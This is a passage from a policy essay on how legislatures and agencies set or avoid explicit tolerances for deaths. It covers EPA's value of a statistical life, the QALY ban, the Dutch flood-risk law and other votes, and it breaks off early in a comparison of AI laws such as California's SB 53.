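In the early 2000s the Bush administration proposed Clear Skies, a plan to change air pollution rules for power plants. EPA estimated the plan's benefits partly by multiplying the number of deaths it would prevent by the value of a statistical life. According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, the agency did one calculation using $6.1 million for everybody and another using $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for people over 70, reasoning that preventing an older person's death gains fewer years of life.

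Opponents called this the "senior death discount". The EPA was then touring the country to ask older Americans how to protect them from pollution, which gave opponents a ready audience. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* describes protesters at a stop in Los Angeles wearing stickers that read "Senior Discount, 37% Off". One activist warned, "Seniors' votes will not be discounted 37%."

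John Graham, who oversaw regulation at the White House's Office of Management and Budget, replied that recent rules had valued each remaining year of life more highly for older people, at $273,000 against $172,000 for those under 65. This didn't answer the complaint, because older people have fewer years left. Suppose a woman of 75 can expect 12 more years and a man of 40 can expect another 40:

12 years × $273,000 = $3.3 million

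40 years × $172,000 = $6.9 million

On 7 May 2003, at the last stop of the tour, EPA administrator Christie Whitman unexpectedly announced that the agency would stop using the lower value, as O'Brien (2003) reported in the *Baltimore Sun*. She said that EPA had never based a decision on the discount, but acknowledged that Graham's method would still accompany the agency's studies, including those on Clear Skies, according to ElderLawAnswers' *Bush Policy Places Lesser Value on Lives of Elderly*. Graham insisted that the approach was valid, but the White House guidance that agencies have followed since 2003 advises against varying the value of a statistical life by age.

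The discount affected the results less than the protests implied. EPA's main analysis put the benefits of Clear Skies at $93 billion, and its alternative analysis put them at $11 billion. Even if everyone saved had been over 70, valuing each life at $2.3 million instead of $6.1 million would have cut the benefits only to about $35 billion. Other assumptions, which were harder to explain on a sticker, must account for the rest of the gap.

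People were angry mainly because EPA had singled out older people. One protester objected to pricing lives at all, asking what family would put a price on a grandparent. But the $6.1 million figure also applied to grandparents, and EPA was able to keep pricing lives once it priced them equally.

### A lower value for everyone

In July 2008 the Associated Press compared EPA's cost-benefit analyses from the previous 12 years and found that the value of a statistical life had fallen by 11 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor's *EPA* lists the values in 2008 dollars. From 1996 to 2003 the agency used values between about $7.8 million and $7.96 million. In 2004, while drafting a major air-pollution rule, it used $7.15 million. In May 2008, in a rule on trains and boats, it left out the usual adjustment for inflation, which reduced the value to $6.9 million.

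A cut of this size can change whether a rule appears worthwhile. If a filter prevented 100 deaths and cost $750 million, its benefits would exceed its cost at $7.8 million per death but not at $6.9 million. Critics accused the agency of lowering the value to weaken pollution rules. In *Cosmic Markdown*, the *Washington Post* reporter Fahrenthold (2008) put the value at about $8.04 million before the cut and $7.22 million after it, and joked that the government had appraised human life like a used car with bad brakes.

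Senators responded with the Restoring the Value of Every American in Environmental Decisions Act, which the Senate's environment committee approved on 17 September 2008 (Congressional Budget Office, *Restoring the Value of Every American in Environmental Decisions Act*, 2008). The bill would have restored the earlier value and required EPA to update it regularly through a process open to the public. Its last recorded action was its formal introduction a week later (ProPublica, *Restoring the Value of Every American in Environmental Decisions Act*).

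The cut applied to everyone, so no age group could feel singled out. The new value was not unusually low, either. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had used $5 million that March, and the Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, noted that EPA's reduced figure was still higher than most other agencies'. Yet the Senate bill dealt only with EPA. A Cato Institute post from the time suggested that the story was newsworthy both because regulators price lives and because they had lowered the price. The contrast with the safety commission suggests that the reduction mattered more than the pricing itself, as negativity bias would predict.

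The bill was also easy for senators to support. It barred EPA from valuing a life below the highest figure it had used before, so senators could vote for a higher value without choosing the number themselves or saying how many deaths it would still allow.

### The ban on a price per healthy year

Health economists compare treatments using the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poorer health as a fraction. A health programme can then set a threshold, such as $50,000 per QALY, and refuse to fund treatments that cost more. England's health service has long used such a threshold.

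The difficulty comes when a treatment extends the lives of people with disabilities. Suppose a $300,000 operation would give each of two patients ten more years. One would be in full health and gain 10 QALYs, at $30,000 each. The other has a disability that the scale rates at 0.5, so she would gain 5 QALYs, at $60,000 each. A programme with a threshold of $50,000 per QALY would pay for the first patient's operation and let the second die, although the operation would extend both lives equally.

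In March 2010 Congress banned this use of the QALY in the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. The U.S. Code now bars a research institute created by the Act from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for deciding which care is cost-effective or recommended. The health secretary may not use such a threshold to decide what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, will cover or pay. The ban extends to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability". Researchers may still calculate QALYs.

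In this case, people were angry before officials had set any figure. Medicare had no QALY threshold, but in August 2009 Sarah Palin, the previous year's Republican candidate for vice-president, had claimed that the bill would set up "death panels" to decide whether her parents and her baby with Down's syndrome deserved care. The provision most often linked to the claim would only have paid doctors for voluntary conversations about care at the end of life. Congress dropped that provision, but people still feared that officials would judge whose life was worth saving. The wording of the QALY ban addresses one well-founded version of that fear, that officials would judge disabled people's lives less worth saving.

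The 2010 ban did not cover Medicaid, which insures people with low incomes. In February 2024 the House of Representatives voted 211 to 208 to extend it to all federal health programmes and to state programmes with federal funding, but the bill did not become law. Legislators were therefore willing to hold a recorded vote on pricing a year of healthy life when the vote was to forbid it. Neither the 2010 law nor the House bill replaced such a price with another limit, although health budgets remained finite.

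### Arizona's transplant patients

In 2010 Arizona faced a large deficit, and its Medicaid agency, AHCCCS, looked for savings. AHCCCS's *Changes to Transplant Coverage* describes a review of patients' outcomes, advice from outside consultants and a public hearing, after which the legislature changed the law. Arizona stopped paying for particular operations, whereas Oregon's legislature had voted on how far down a ranked list of treatments the state would pay. From 1 October 2010 Arizona's Medicaid program no longer covered seven types of transplant for adults, including lung transplants, some heart and bone marrow transplants, and liver transplants for people with hepatitis C.

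According to KFF Health News' *Arizona State Dem. Lawmakers Push For Restoring Medicaid Transplant Money*, Arizona's cut to Medicaid transplant funding would save $1.4 million, less than 0.2 per cent of an $825 million deficit. It affected 98 people waiting for transplants. Democratic legislators pointed out that the state had recently spent $20 million on the roof of a sports arena. They blamed Governor Jan Brewer, who could have called a special session to restore the money.

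*Two Dead Since Arizona Medicaid Program Slashed Transplant Coverage* (Allen, 2011) reported that two of the patients had died by early January 2011. It was unclear whether transplants would have saved them. Gravagna, a 44-year-old patient, told a reporter that the governor was "signing death warrants", in an article republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for national health insurance. Experts and patients also disputed the evidence. The National Patient Advocate Foundation said that legislators had relied on agency data that showed limited success rates and that many specialists questioned.

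On 6 April 2011 Brewer signed a bill that restored coverage of the transplants from 1 April (AHCCCS 2011), ending a cut that had lasted six months.

Arizona published success rates and a budget saving, and opponents of the cut worked out the tradeoff without any official having to say what a patient's life was worth. If the cut caused even one death, the state saved at most $1.4 million per death, about a fifth of the value that caused the uproar over EPA in 2008. But the argument in Arizona was about named patients, and it compared their lives with the cost of a roof. The hospital director in Tetlock's experiment faced a similar choice.

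The case also shows that legislators may still be blamed if they leave out the number. Leaving it out gave these legislators little protection once reporters could interview the people who would die. Reporters could not have done this for an air-pollution rule that allowed the same number of deaths, because nobody would have known in advance who the victims would be.

### EPA's decision to stop pricing deaths

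In January 2026 EPA issued a final rule on emissions from new gas turbines, most of which generate electricity. In its economic analysis of the rule, EPA (2026) said that it "is no longer monetizing benefits" from reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. Joselow (2026) reported in the *New York Times* article *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that the agency planned to apply this change generally when regulating industry.

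EPA said it would continue to quantify emissions, but it didn't replace the dollar value with a count of deaths. Readers of the analysis therefore have to compare costs in dollars with emissions in tons.

| Effect of the turbine rule | How EPA expressed it |
|---|---|
| Operators' costs, 2025–2032 | A net saving of $34 million to $87 million |
| Nitrogen oxides, which help form both pollutants, in 2032 | A fall of 15 to 296 tons |
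| Deaths and illness from fine particles and ozone | Described in words |

EPA estimated that nitrogen oxide emissions would rise by 41 to 88 tons in 2027 because the rule loosened the limit for some efficient turbines. The Biden administration's stricter 2024 proposal had estimated health benefits of up to $670 million, according to E&E News' *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*. There is no comparable estimate of the final rule's health benefits or harms.

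EPA's main reason was uncertainty, and it argued that earlier analyses had given the public "a false sense of precision". It also criticised its own shortcut of multiplying tons of pollution by a national average benefit per ton, because a ton released beside a large city harms more people than a ton in a desert. It questioned whether to count benefits in places where the air already meets the national standards. It described those standards as the divide between clean air and air with an unacceptable level of pollution.

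The point about national averages is fair. But an agency that doubts an estimate can publish a range, as Joseph Goffman, who ran EPA's air office under Biden, told Hirji in *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*. Economists at the research institute Resources for the Future examine each of EPA's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*. They note that the agency had published ranges for decades, and that its new analysis still gives dollar costs for industry with little discussion of their uncertainty. They also cite repeated expert reviews that found no safe threshold for fine particles. EPA's appeal to the national standards thus revives the assumption that Senator Muskie admitted in 1977 was inaccurate.

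The decision had less legal effect than many critics suggested. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to base its limits for new turbines on the best control system, taking its cost into account. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, explains that this does not involve weighing the cost against the value of lives saved, and that the Biden proposal hadn't done so either. Presidents since Carter have used executive orders to require economic analyses of major rules. The White House uses the results when it reviews rules, and agencies use them to defend rules in public. Richard Revesz, an environmental law scholar, said in KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that he fears officials will find health benefits easier to ignore when only the costs have a dollar figure.

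### Whether silence drew less criticism

Dropping the figure also brought EPA criticism. A *New York Times* headline accused the agency of valuing human life at "Zero Dollars". Viscusi, the economist who studied how jurors punish companies for pricing safety, called a zero value "unprecedented" in Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). In February more than two dozen Democratic senators opened an investigation, according to ABC News' *Senate Democrats launch investigation into new EPA rule on air pollution*. EPA's spokeswoman said that not putting a dollar value on health did not mean ignoring it. The agency also said it would resume the calculations once its models met "rigorous" standards, according to Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026).

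The reaction in 2026 was at least as fierce as in 2008, though nobody has measured the criticism in the three EPA disputes on a common scale. The 2026 criticism came mostly from experts, former officials, environmental groups and politicians. In 2003, older people complained in person, and EPA gave way within months.

Environmental groups had long complained that Graham's economic methods devalued human life, and in 2026 such groups complained that EPA had stopped putting an economic value on it. These complaints are fairly consistent, because EPA made clean air appear less valuable each time it introduced a lower figure in 2003, reduced one in 2008 and removed it in 2026. People who wanted strict pollution rules therefore had a reason to object to all three changes. The disputes suggest that critics respond to whether a change raises or lowers the apparent value of clean air at least as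 much as to pricing a life at all.

This makes 2026 a poor test of what a legislature risks by saying nothing. EPA withdrew an existing figure, which gave newspapers something to compare, whereas a legislature that has never adopted a number has nothing to withdraw. Congress wrote the Clean Air Act of 1970 without requiring a price on life. The lawyers' analysis suggests that members may have understood how much people dislike such prices, though it offers no direct evidence of that motive. More than fifty years later, the anger over the missing price was directed at EPA.

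### Silence and disclosure

*Tragic Choices* (1978), by the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, gives a stronger reason than politicians' convenience for hiding how many deaths a policy accepts. Some goods, such as artificial kidneys, are too scarce to save everyone. A society has to decide how much of them to provide and then who gets them, and either decision can contradict its belief that every life is beyond price. Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that societies often choose in ways that hide this contradiction. A society may set the total through a budget that nobody describes as a decision about deaths, and leave the selection to doctors, a lottery or a jury that gives no reasons.

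In the early 1960s Seattle had far more patients with kidney failure than dialysis machines, and a committee of local citizens chose who would be treated. Many readers were appalled when a magazine article revealed that the committee had considered factors like income and church attendance. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare to almost everyone with kidney failure, so nobody had to choose between those patients. Congress gave no such guarantee to people with other fatal diseases, although no committee was visibly turning them away.

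On this view, concealment is worthwhile because people who believe that life is priceless may be quicker to rescue a trapped miner or care for a disabled stranger, and a published price could weaken that habit. But Calabresi and Bobbitt also thought that concealment sacrifices honesty, which people value too. Nor did they think it lasts, because once someone exposes a method, society moves to another with different faults. Arizona's quick reversal and EPA's changes of method fit this pattern.

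The case for disclosure is that hidden choices can waste lives. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (1995), Tammy Tengs, John Graham (who later defended the lower value for older people) and colleagues collected cost estimates for 587 ways of saving lives. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion for each year of life saved. The median was $19,000 per life-year for medical measures, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins. At those medians, the money needed to gain one year of life by controlling toxins would gain about 147 years through medicine. The following year, Tengs and Graham estimated that moving money among 185 of the measures could prevent about 60,000 more deaths annually at no extra cost.

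Lisa Heinzerling, a law professor, objected that agencies had never adopted many of the costly toxin controls in these studies, so much of the supposedly wasted money had never been spent and could not be redirected. A society could also reasonably pay more to protect a factory's neighbours than to protect motorcyclists, because the neighbours did not choose their risk and may get nothing in return for it. Neither objection explains a range from less than nothing to $10 billion, but together they make the estimate of 60,000 deaths much less reliable.

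Tengs and colleagues also took their estimates from published analyses. Anyone who gathered the figures could therefore have found the inequality, and publishing them had not removed it. Disclosure is more reliable as a way for outsiders to notice when officials change a figure. The Associated Press discovered the 2008 reduction by comparing EPA's own documents. If the agency had never published a value, it could have given less weight to lives without leaving evidence of the change.

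Figures also enter public debate when officials don't publish any. After EPA moved to repeal standards for cars and power plants, an outside analysis, Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, estimated that the resulting air pollution would add about $780 billion to the lost benefits. Industry groups can publish estimates too, but voters then have to choose between rival figures without an official one that either side can challenge through the agency's procedures.

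On balance, the argument for disclosure is stronger, at least for statistical lives. Silence may protect people's belief that life is priceless, but it also makes it harder to find out when a cheap safeguard could save lives. Whoever publishes a figure still attracts anger, though, so a legislator could accept everything Tengs and colleagues found and prefer that someone else publish the figure.

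Officials can avoid some of that anger by counting only the deaths they prevent. When EPA tightened its standard for fine particles in 2024, it said in the first paragraph of its press release that the change would prevent up to 4,500 premature deaths in 2032. That paragraph did not include how many people would still die from air that met the new standard.

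## Legislatures that did vote on risk numbers

On 7 July 2016 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, passed a law that limits a person's chance of dying in a flood. The Tweede Kamer's official record, *Stemming Wijziging van de Waterwet en enkele andere wetten* (2016), shows that the vote was unanimous. This law is the clearest case of a legislature voting openly for a numeric risk tolerance. Legislators in Oregon, Washington and Stockholm have also held votes that decided how many people would die, but they left the number out, hid it in a ranking or set it at zero.

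### The Dutch flood standards

Without dikes, dunes and dams, about 60 per cent of the Netherlands would regularly be under water. Nine million people live in that area, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Memorie van toelichting* (2016), the government's explanation of its flood protection bill. The bill's preamble, in the Tweede Kamer's *Voorstel van wet* (2016), calls for a level of protection at which a person's chance of dying in a flood is no greater than 1 in 100,000 a year. This limit is ten times stricter than Britain's upper limit for people living near a nuclear site, and about a quarter of the average risk of dying in Dutch traffic, which TU Delft's *Safety Standards* puts at about 4 in 100,000 a year.

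If all nine million people carried the full permitted risk, the total would be:

9,000,000 people × 1/100,000 per person per year = 90 expected deaths per year

The true figure should be lower once the dikes meet the standard, because many areas get more than the basic level of protection. The deaths would come in rare floods that might kill hundreds or thousands at once. The preamble gives only the risk to one person, so members did not have to vote for a total number of deaths.

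The bill also limits the yearly chance that each of more than 200 stretches of dike, dune or dam, known as dike segments, will fail and cause a serious flood. The limits range from 1 in 100, mostly along the river Maas in the south, to 1 in 1,000,000 for about a kilometre of dike beside the Borssele nuclear power station. Most segments also have a stricter "signal value". When a segment no longer meets it, the dike's manager must tell the minister and can apply for money to strengthen the dike.

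### From a risk of death to a dike

To get from the basic protection level to a limit for one segment, engineers need to know how many people would leave before the flood and how likely it is to kill those who stay. The calculation is:

permitted chance of a flood = permitted risk of death ÷ (share who stay × chance that a flood kills someone who stays)

The government's explanation includes a simple example that leaves out evacuation. If a flood would kill 1 in 100 people and happens once every 1,000 years on average, each person's yearly risk of dying in a flood is 1 in 100,000.

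Segment 43-5, on the river Waal, is a real case. Deltares' *Veranderingen in inzichten en gegevens gerelateerd aan de normering* (2024), an evaluation by a Dutch water research institute, lists the figures that engineers used. They assumed that 56 per cent of people would get out in time and that the flood would kill 29.6 per cent of the rest:

1/100,000 ÷ (0.44 × 0.296) ≈ 1/13,000 per year

Dutch standards come in steps that differ by a factor of about three, such as 1 in 3,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 30,000. Parliament approved the nearest step, 1 in 10,000, as the limit. The rounding leaves a calculated risk of about 1.3 in 100,000, slightly more than the preamble allows. For the signal value, engineers halved the permitted risk of death, which gives about 1 in 26,000 and rounds to 1 in 30,000.

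The 29.6 per cent turned out to be wrong. Engineers had estimated that a breach in segment 43-5 would kill 7.6 per cent of the people who stayed. They multiplied this by 3.9 because other segments protect the same neighbourhoods and could fail too. Deltares later added up the risks from each segment directly and found that the multiplication was not justified there. With 7.6 per cent, the result is:

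1/100,000 ÷ (0.44 × 0.076) ≈ 1/3,300 per year

This rounds to 1 in 3,000, so parliament had voted for a limit about three times stricter than its own rule required. Members could judge whether a 1 in 100,000 risk of death was acceptable, but hardly any could have found a mistake like this in the annexes.

Engineers also judge each neighbourhood by its median risk, so people in the lowest-lying houses may face more than the promised maximum of 1 in 100,000 even if their neighbourhood passes.

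### The role of cost-benefit analysis

The basic protection level is a minimum, and two other criteria can make a segment's limit stricter. For the first, planners calculated the chance of flooding that would minimize the total of dike-strengthening costs and expected flood damage, including deaths at a money value. For the second, they asked for extra protection where a flood could kill very many people. The strictest of the three results set the limit for most segments, though officials took other considerations into account for a few.

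The economic results depend heavily on assumptions that few voters follow. One is the discount rate, which determines how much less a future loss counts than a present one, and which Dutch officials revise regularly. Deltares reports that a newer, lower discount rate, together with lower expected growth, would change an optimal flood risk of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,400.

The law therefore relies on a price per life, but the bill doesn't contain one. Members voted for an equal minimum for everybody and a list of dike limits, while the comparison of lives with money appeared only in the background studies. Fiske and Tetlock's theory implies that the equal minimum was the easier part to vote for.

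### How parliament came to approve the numbers

In February 1953 a storm surge flooded the south-west of the Netherlands and killed about 1,800 people. A government committee then proposed limits on the yearly chance that the water would rise above the level a dike was built for. The limit for the most populous part of Holland was 1 in 10,000, based on a cost-benefit analysis. These standards did not explicitly take the risk of death into account. By 2016, Dutch legislators had been used to probabilities in flood policy for decades.

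No new disaster prompted the change. In 2007 the government set up a second committee, which advised it to make the country ten times safer. Studies in 2011 found that most areas did not need this, but that some places along the rivers needed more protection. In April 2012 two members of parliament, one from a governing party and one from the opposition, proposed a motion for new standards based on a death risk of 1 in 100,000. Legislators had asked for the number in public four years before they voted on it, the opposite of what a theory of blame avoidance predicts.

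Only three members came to the committee debate on 4 July 2016, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2016). One called it a very special moment in Dutch history and regretted that so few colleagues were there. Another spent part of his time discussing grants for historic windmills, which could pump water in an emergency. The minister took the small number of questions as a sign of support for the standards.

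The number itself caused little dispute. The main disagreement, which took up much of the debate, was over who would pay if a dike failed. The bill made public dike managers liable for the damage even if they had done nothing wrong. Two Christian parties proposed an amendment to limit liability to cases of fault, and one of their members warned that a regional water board with an income of €70 million a year could face claims of €5 billion. The minister objected that the amendment would make it harder for citizens to get compensation. The sponsors withdrew it before the final vote.

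The long deadline also made the vote safer for members. The standards took effect on 1 January 2017, but dikes don't have to meet them until 2050, when few of the members who voted will still be in office. By January 2026, 230 of the 1,400 kilometres of dike that needed strengthening met the standard, according to the infrastructure minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Brief van de minister van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat*, 2026).

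### Looser limits on the islands

A minister can now change a segment's limit without a new act of parliament. In 2024 the flood standards moved into a broader environmental law (Delta Programme, *Delta Decision*). That law contains the basic protection level, while the segment limits are in an annex to a government decree (PreventionWeb, *Implementing new safety norms in the Netherlands*).

In January 2026 the minister announced plans to change some of these limits. The limit for segment 43-5 would become 1 in 3,000, correcting the earlier mistake. The limit would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 on Schiermonnikoog, one of the Wadden Islands off the north coast, and from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 100 for one segment on Terschelling. Earlier calculations used very cautious assumptions about evacuation from the islands. Newer ones include people moving to higher ground, and better simulations also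 predict fewer deaths. The basic protection level would stay the same.

The plan caused unrest on the islands, and a motion in parliament asked the government to wait until it had talked to the region. The minister replied in a second letter that experts are responsible for calculating the standards (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, *Stand van zaken normering primaire keringen*, 2026). Deltares, whose experts did much of the calculating, had written that choosing a standard is a political decision. Islanders also had a practical objection, because a looser limit removes most of a planned dike project on Schiermonnikoog and the local improvements that would have come with it. The government has agreed to consider a new safety plan for the islands at the end of 2026, before it completes the change.

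As with EPA's value of a statistical life in 2008, the trouble came when officials changed a number in a way that sounded less safe. Ten years earlier, members had been able to vote for standards that the government expected to make a flood with more than 1,000 deaths almost 50 times less likely.

### Oregon's list of treatments

Oregon's legislature voted on a number that was harder to present as an improvement. In 1987 it had stopped paying for most organ transplants under Medicaid and spent the money on other care. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old with leukaemia, died while his family tried to raise money for a bone-marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, a doctor and president of the state senate, argued that Oregon should insure everyone below the poverty line and openly limit which treatments it paid for.

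The legislature adopted his plan in 1989 with support from both parties. A commission of doctors, other health workers and members of the public ranked the treatments. Actuaries then calculated the cost of covering the list down to each line, and the legislature decided how far down the state would pay. Legislators could not move a treatment up or down the list, so no member could rescue one group of patients or be accused of abandoning another.

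The commission's first attempt, in 1990, relied on cost-effectiveness and produced some strange results, such as ranking tooth capping above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill a woman within hours. In *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*, Hadorn (1991) attributed the public's dismay to a "rule of rescue", people's sense that they must save an identifiable person in danger whatever it costs. The commission then sorted treatments into broad categories, put the most vital ones first and moved many other treatments by hand. In 1991 the legislature agreed to pay for the first 587 of the 709 lines on the new list, which had life support for babies weighing under 500 grams near the bottom.

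The federal government had to approve the plan and refused in 1992, saying the ranking undervalued the lives of people with disabilities. It approved a revised version in 1993, and the plan began in 1994.

Legislators voted on where to draw the line on the list knowing that some patients would go without treatment, and everyone could see which treatments fell below it. The line was still not a numeric risk tolerance, since "587" gives no probability or number of deaths. The commission took most of the criticism for the order of the list, while legislators could say that they had funded as much as the budget allowed and that more than 100,000 people would gain insurance.

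The line also did not lead to harsh cuts. In *Rationing Medical Care* (2001), Oberlander, Marmor and Jacobs found that the list had saved only about 2 per cent of the programme's costs in its first five years. They argue that making the exclusions visible built support for more spending, funded partly by a tobacco tax. The federal government resisted attempts to move the line up. Oregon's experience suggests that an open vote may make legislators more generous, but it is weak evidence that they will openly accept many deaths.

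### Two votes on road deaths

In 1995 the US Congress voted to abolish the national speed limit, although safety officials had forecast that this would cause up to about 6,400 extra deaths a year. Congress had set the limit at 55 miles per hour in 1974 to save fuel, and in 1987 had let states raise it to 65 on rural interstate highways. President Clinton said the repeal deeply disturbed him, but he signed the bill.

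The act did not state a number of deaths. The repeal was one provision in a large bill that designated a network of 160,000 miles of important roads and released federal money to build and repair them. The repeal also let each state choose its own limits, so a member of Congress could say she had voted for local control. Opponents could quote the official forecast against her, but they couldn't show which crashes her vote had caused.

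The early figures made her position easier. Road deaths rose only from 41,817 in 1995 to 42,065 in 1996, and deaths per mile driven fell. Only statistical analysis could detect the extra deaths. *Long-Term Effects of Repealing the National Maximum Speed Limit in the United States* (Friedman, Hedeker and Richter, 2009) attributed 12,545 deaths between 1995 and 2005 to higher limits, or roughly 1,200 a year. That is far below the forecast but similar to the toll of several large airliner crashes every year. The estimate depends on how road deaths would have changed without the higher limits, as cars became safer and driving habits changed.

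Economists have used the earlier change to estimate the dollar value such decisions place on a life. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) compared the time drivers saved with the additional deaths in states that raised their rural limits after 1987. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each life lost. At average wages, that time was worth about $1.5 million in 1997 dollars, roughly a quarter of the value EPA placed on preventing a death at the time. States accepted this trade-off without having to vote on either figure.

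In October 1997, Sweden's parliament adopted Vision Zero, the goal that nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. Its designers rejected trading life and health for other benefits. They also made the people who design roads and vehicles more responsible for safety, reasoning that drivers will always make mistakes. Sweden then put barriers between oncoming lanes on many roads and lowered speed limits where people walk.

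Zero is the safest number a politician can vote for. Nobody can accuse her of accepting deaths, and Sweden's goal had no deadline for her to miss. The Swedish parliament did add an interim target in 1998, to halve road deaths to about 270 by 2007, but 471 people died that year. A target of 270 deaths is numerically the same as a tolerance of 270, but calling it a target presents those deaths as a stage on the way to zero.

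Even with a goal of zero, Swedish road planners still weigh safety against cost, using a value of a statistical life to compare projects. The goal may have helped win funding for safer roads. Road deaths had fallen to about 200 by 2020, less than half the number in 1997, but they also fell in countries without such a goal, and the pandemic reduced traffic in 2020.

### What made these votes possible

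Several conditions might make an explicit vote safer for legislators, and the four cases share some of them.

| Condition | Dutch floods | Oregon's list | US speed limits | Vision Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A past disaster | The 1953 flood | One child's death | No | No |
| A regular record of losses | No, mostly models | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Experts who proposed the number | Yes | Yes, for the ranking | No, officials warned against repeal | Yes |
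| Support across parties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benefits to the people at risk | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |

Support across parties is the only condition that all four cases clearly meet. It leaves no opposing party to campaign against the number. But this support may be as much a result of low political risk as a cause of it, because parties find it easier to agree on a number that none of them expects to be unpopular.

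A past disaster helped the Dutch by making flood protection an accepted national task, but Sweden and the US Congress voted without one. In Oregon, legislators could blame the experts on the commission for the order of the list. When Congress repealed the speed limit, experts opposed the repeal, and members protected themselves by leaving the number out.

A vote is also easier when the people who face the risk get the benefit. Drivers who want to travel faster accept some of the danger themselves, though pedestrians and careful drivers share it. Oregon fits less well, because the people who lost coverage for a treatment were poor and the legislators were not on Medicaid. But many of the people who gained insurance were also poor, which gave the plan a defence that Arizona's transplant cuts lacked.

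A regular record of losses can work against legislators. Swedish voters could count 471 deaths and see that the country had missed its target, and voters could check the invented legislator's limit of "no more than 300 deaths a year" the same way. Nobody can check a Dutch limit of 1 in 10,000 like this, since a segment that meets it will probably not fail in anyone's lifetime. Even a catastrophic flood would not prove the limit too loose, because the law allows for rare floods.

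These conditions cannot fully explain why some legislatures voted. American aviation has a history of disasters, good records of accidents, respected engineers and passengers who benefit from the flights that put them at risk, yet the Federal Aviation Administration sets the risk numbers rather than Congress. Looking only at legislatures that voted also doesn't show how often the same conditions existed without a vote.

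The source of the danger may matter as much. Dutch members of parliament were deciding how well the state would protect people from the sea, and the law's term for the figure is "protection level". If a company creates the danger, the same figure looks like permission to kill. The Netherlands also caps the yearly risk that a hazardous plant may impose on its neighbours at one in a million, but it set that cap by decree rather than in a statute.

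Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA must reconsider its standard for an industry if the industry's toxic emissions leave the most exposed person with a lifetime cancer risk of at least one in a million. The Act does not cap the risk at that level, and EPA generally treats risks of up to about 100 in a million as acceptable.

### Voting on a package

Legislators who agree that a decision is necessary may still refuse to vote for their own constituents' share of the loss. Many members of Congress thought the country had too many military bases, but each fought to keep the base in her own district, and the Defense Department closed no major bases for about a decade before 1988.

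From 1990, Congress used an independent commission to help decide which military bases to close. The defence secretary proposed a list of closures, the commission revised it, and the president had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress passed a resolution within 45 days to block them all. Members could not amend the list, so they could not save one base by trading votes with colleagues.

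This design protects members from blame by making it harder to trace a base closure to any one member's vote. Members vote to create the commission before anyone knows which bases will close, and a member whose district loses one can later vote against the list, knowing that it will survive. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against blocking that year's list. Five rounds closed more than 350 installations.

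A similar commission could propose a single list of tolerated risks for dams, chemical plants and other dangers. Legislators could support the list as a fair bargain, and the numbers would at least be public. But voters would learn little about which of the risks their own legislator accepted, and legislators could easily blame the commission for any number it set badly.

Under another American proposal, the Regulations from the Executive in Need of Scrutiny (REINS) Act, most major agency rules would no longer take effect if Congress did nothing. Both chambers would have to approve each of these rules, generally those with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year, within about 70 working days. Members would vote on each rule as a whole, without amendments. The House passed versions of the bill in 2011, 2013, 2015, 2017 and 2023, but none became law.

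Supporters argue, much as Schoenbrod does, that voting on agency rules would make legislators answer for the rules they now criticise. If Congress had voted on OSHA's 1987 benzene limit, a member who voted for it would have approved a rule that still left about 10 expected deaths per 1,000 workers, and one who voted against it would have kept a limit that allowed about 95. Either member would have had a recorded vote to defend, but OSHA issued the rule without a vote in Congress.

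Under REINS, however, members would still escape some of the blame because the agency would choose the number. A member could say that she supported it as the best offer available or opposed it because of its cost. Inaction would also favour whoever benefits from having no rule. If either chamber ran out of time to vote, the old benzene limit would stay in force, with its additional 85 deaths per 1,000 workers.

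## What AI laws and bills say in place of a tolerated probability

American and European AI laws contain numbers such as death counts, sums of money and amounts of computing power, but none of the laws and bills below includes a tolerated probability of death. A proposed ban on superintelligence comes closest, because it would in effect set the tolerance at zero for one kind of system. The others rely on a definition, an adjective, a comparison of benefits with risks, or criteria that somebody else has to write.

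| Law or bill | What it has in place of a tolerated probability | Who decides how much risk is tolerable |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A definition of catastrophe that starts above 50 deaths or serious injuries | The developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A similar approach to SB 53 | The developer |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" | The system's provider |
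| EU code of practice | Acceptance criteria for each risk | The developer that signs |
| California's SB 813 | Methods that a voluntary verifier proposes | The verifier and its client |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Benefits that outweigh catastrophic risk | A licensed verifier, under the Commerce Department |
| Senate talks on a duty of care | "Reasonable" precautions | Not settled |
| Sanders and Casar's proposal | A ban on superintelligence | Congress |

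### Laws that define a catastrophe

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. The law applies to frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

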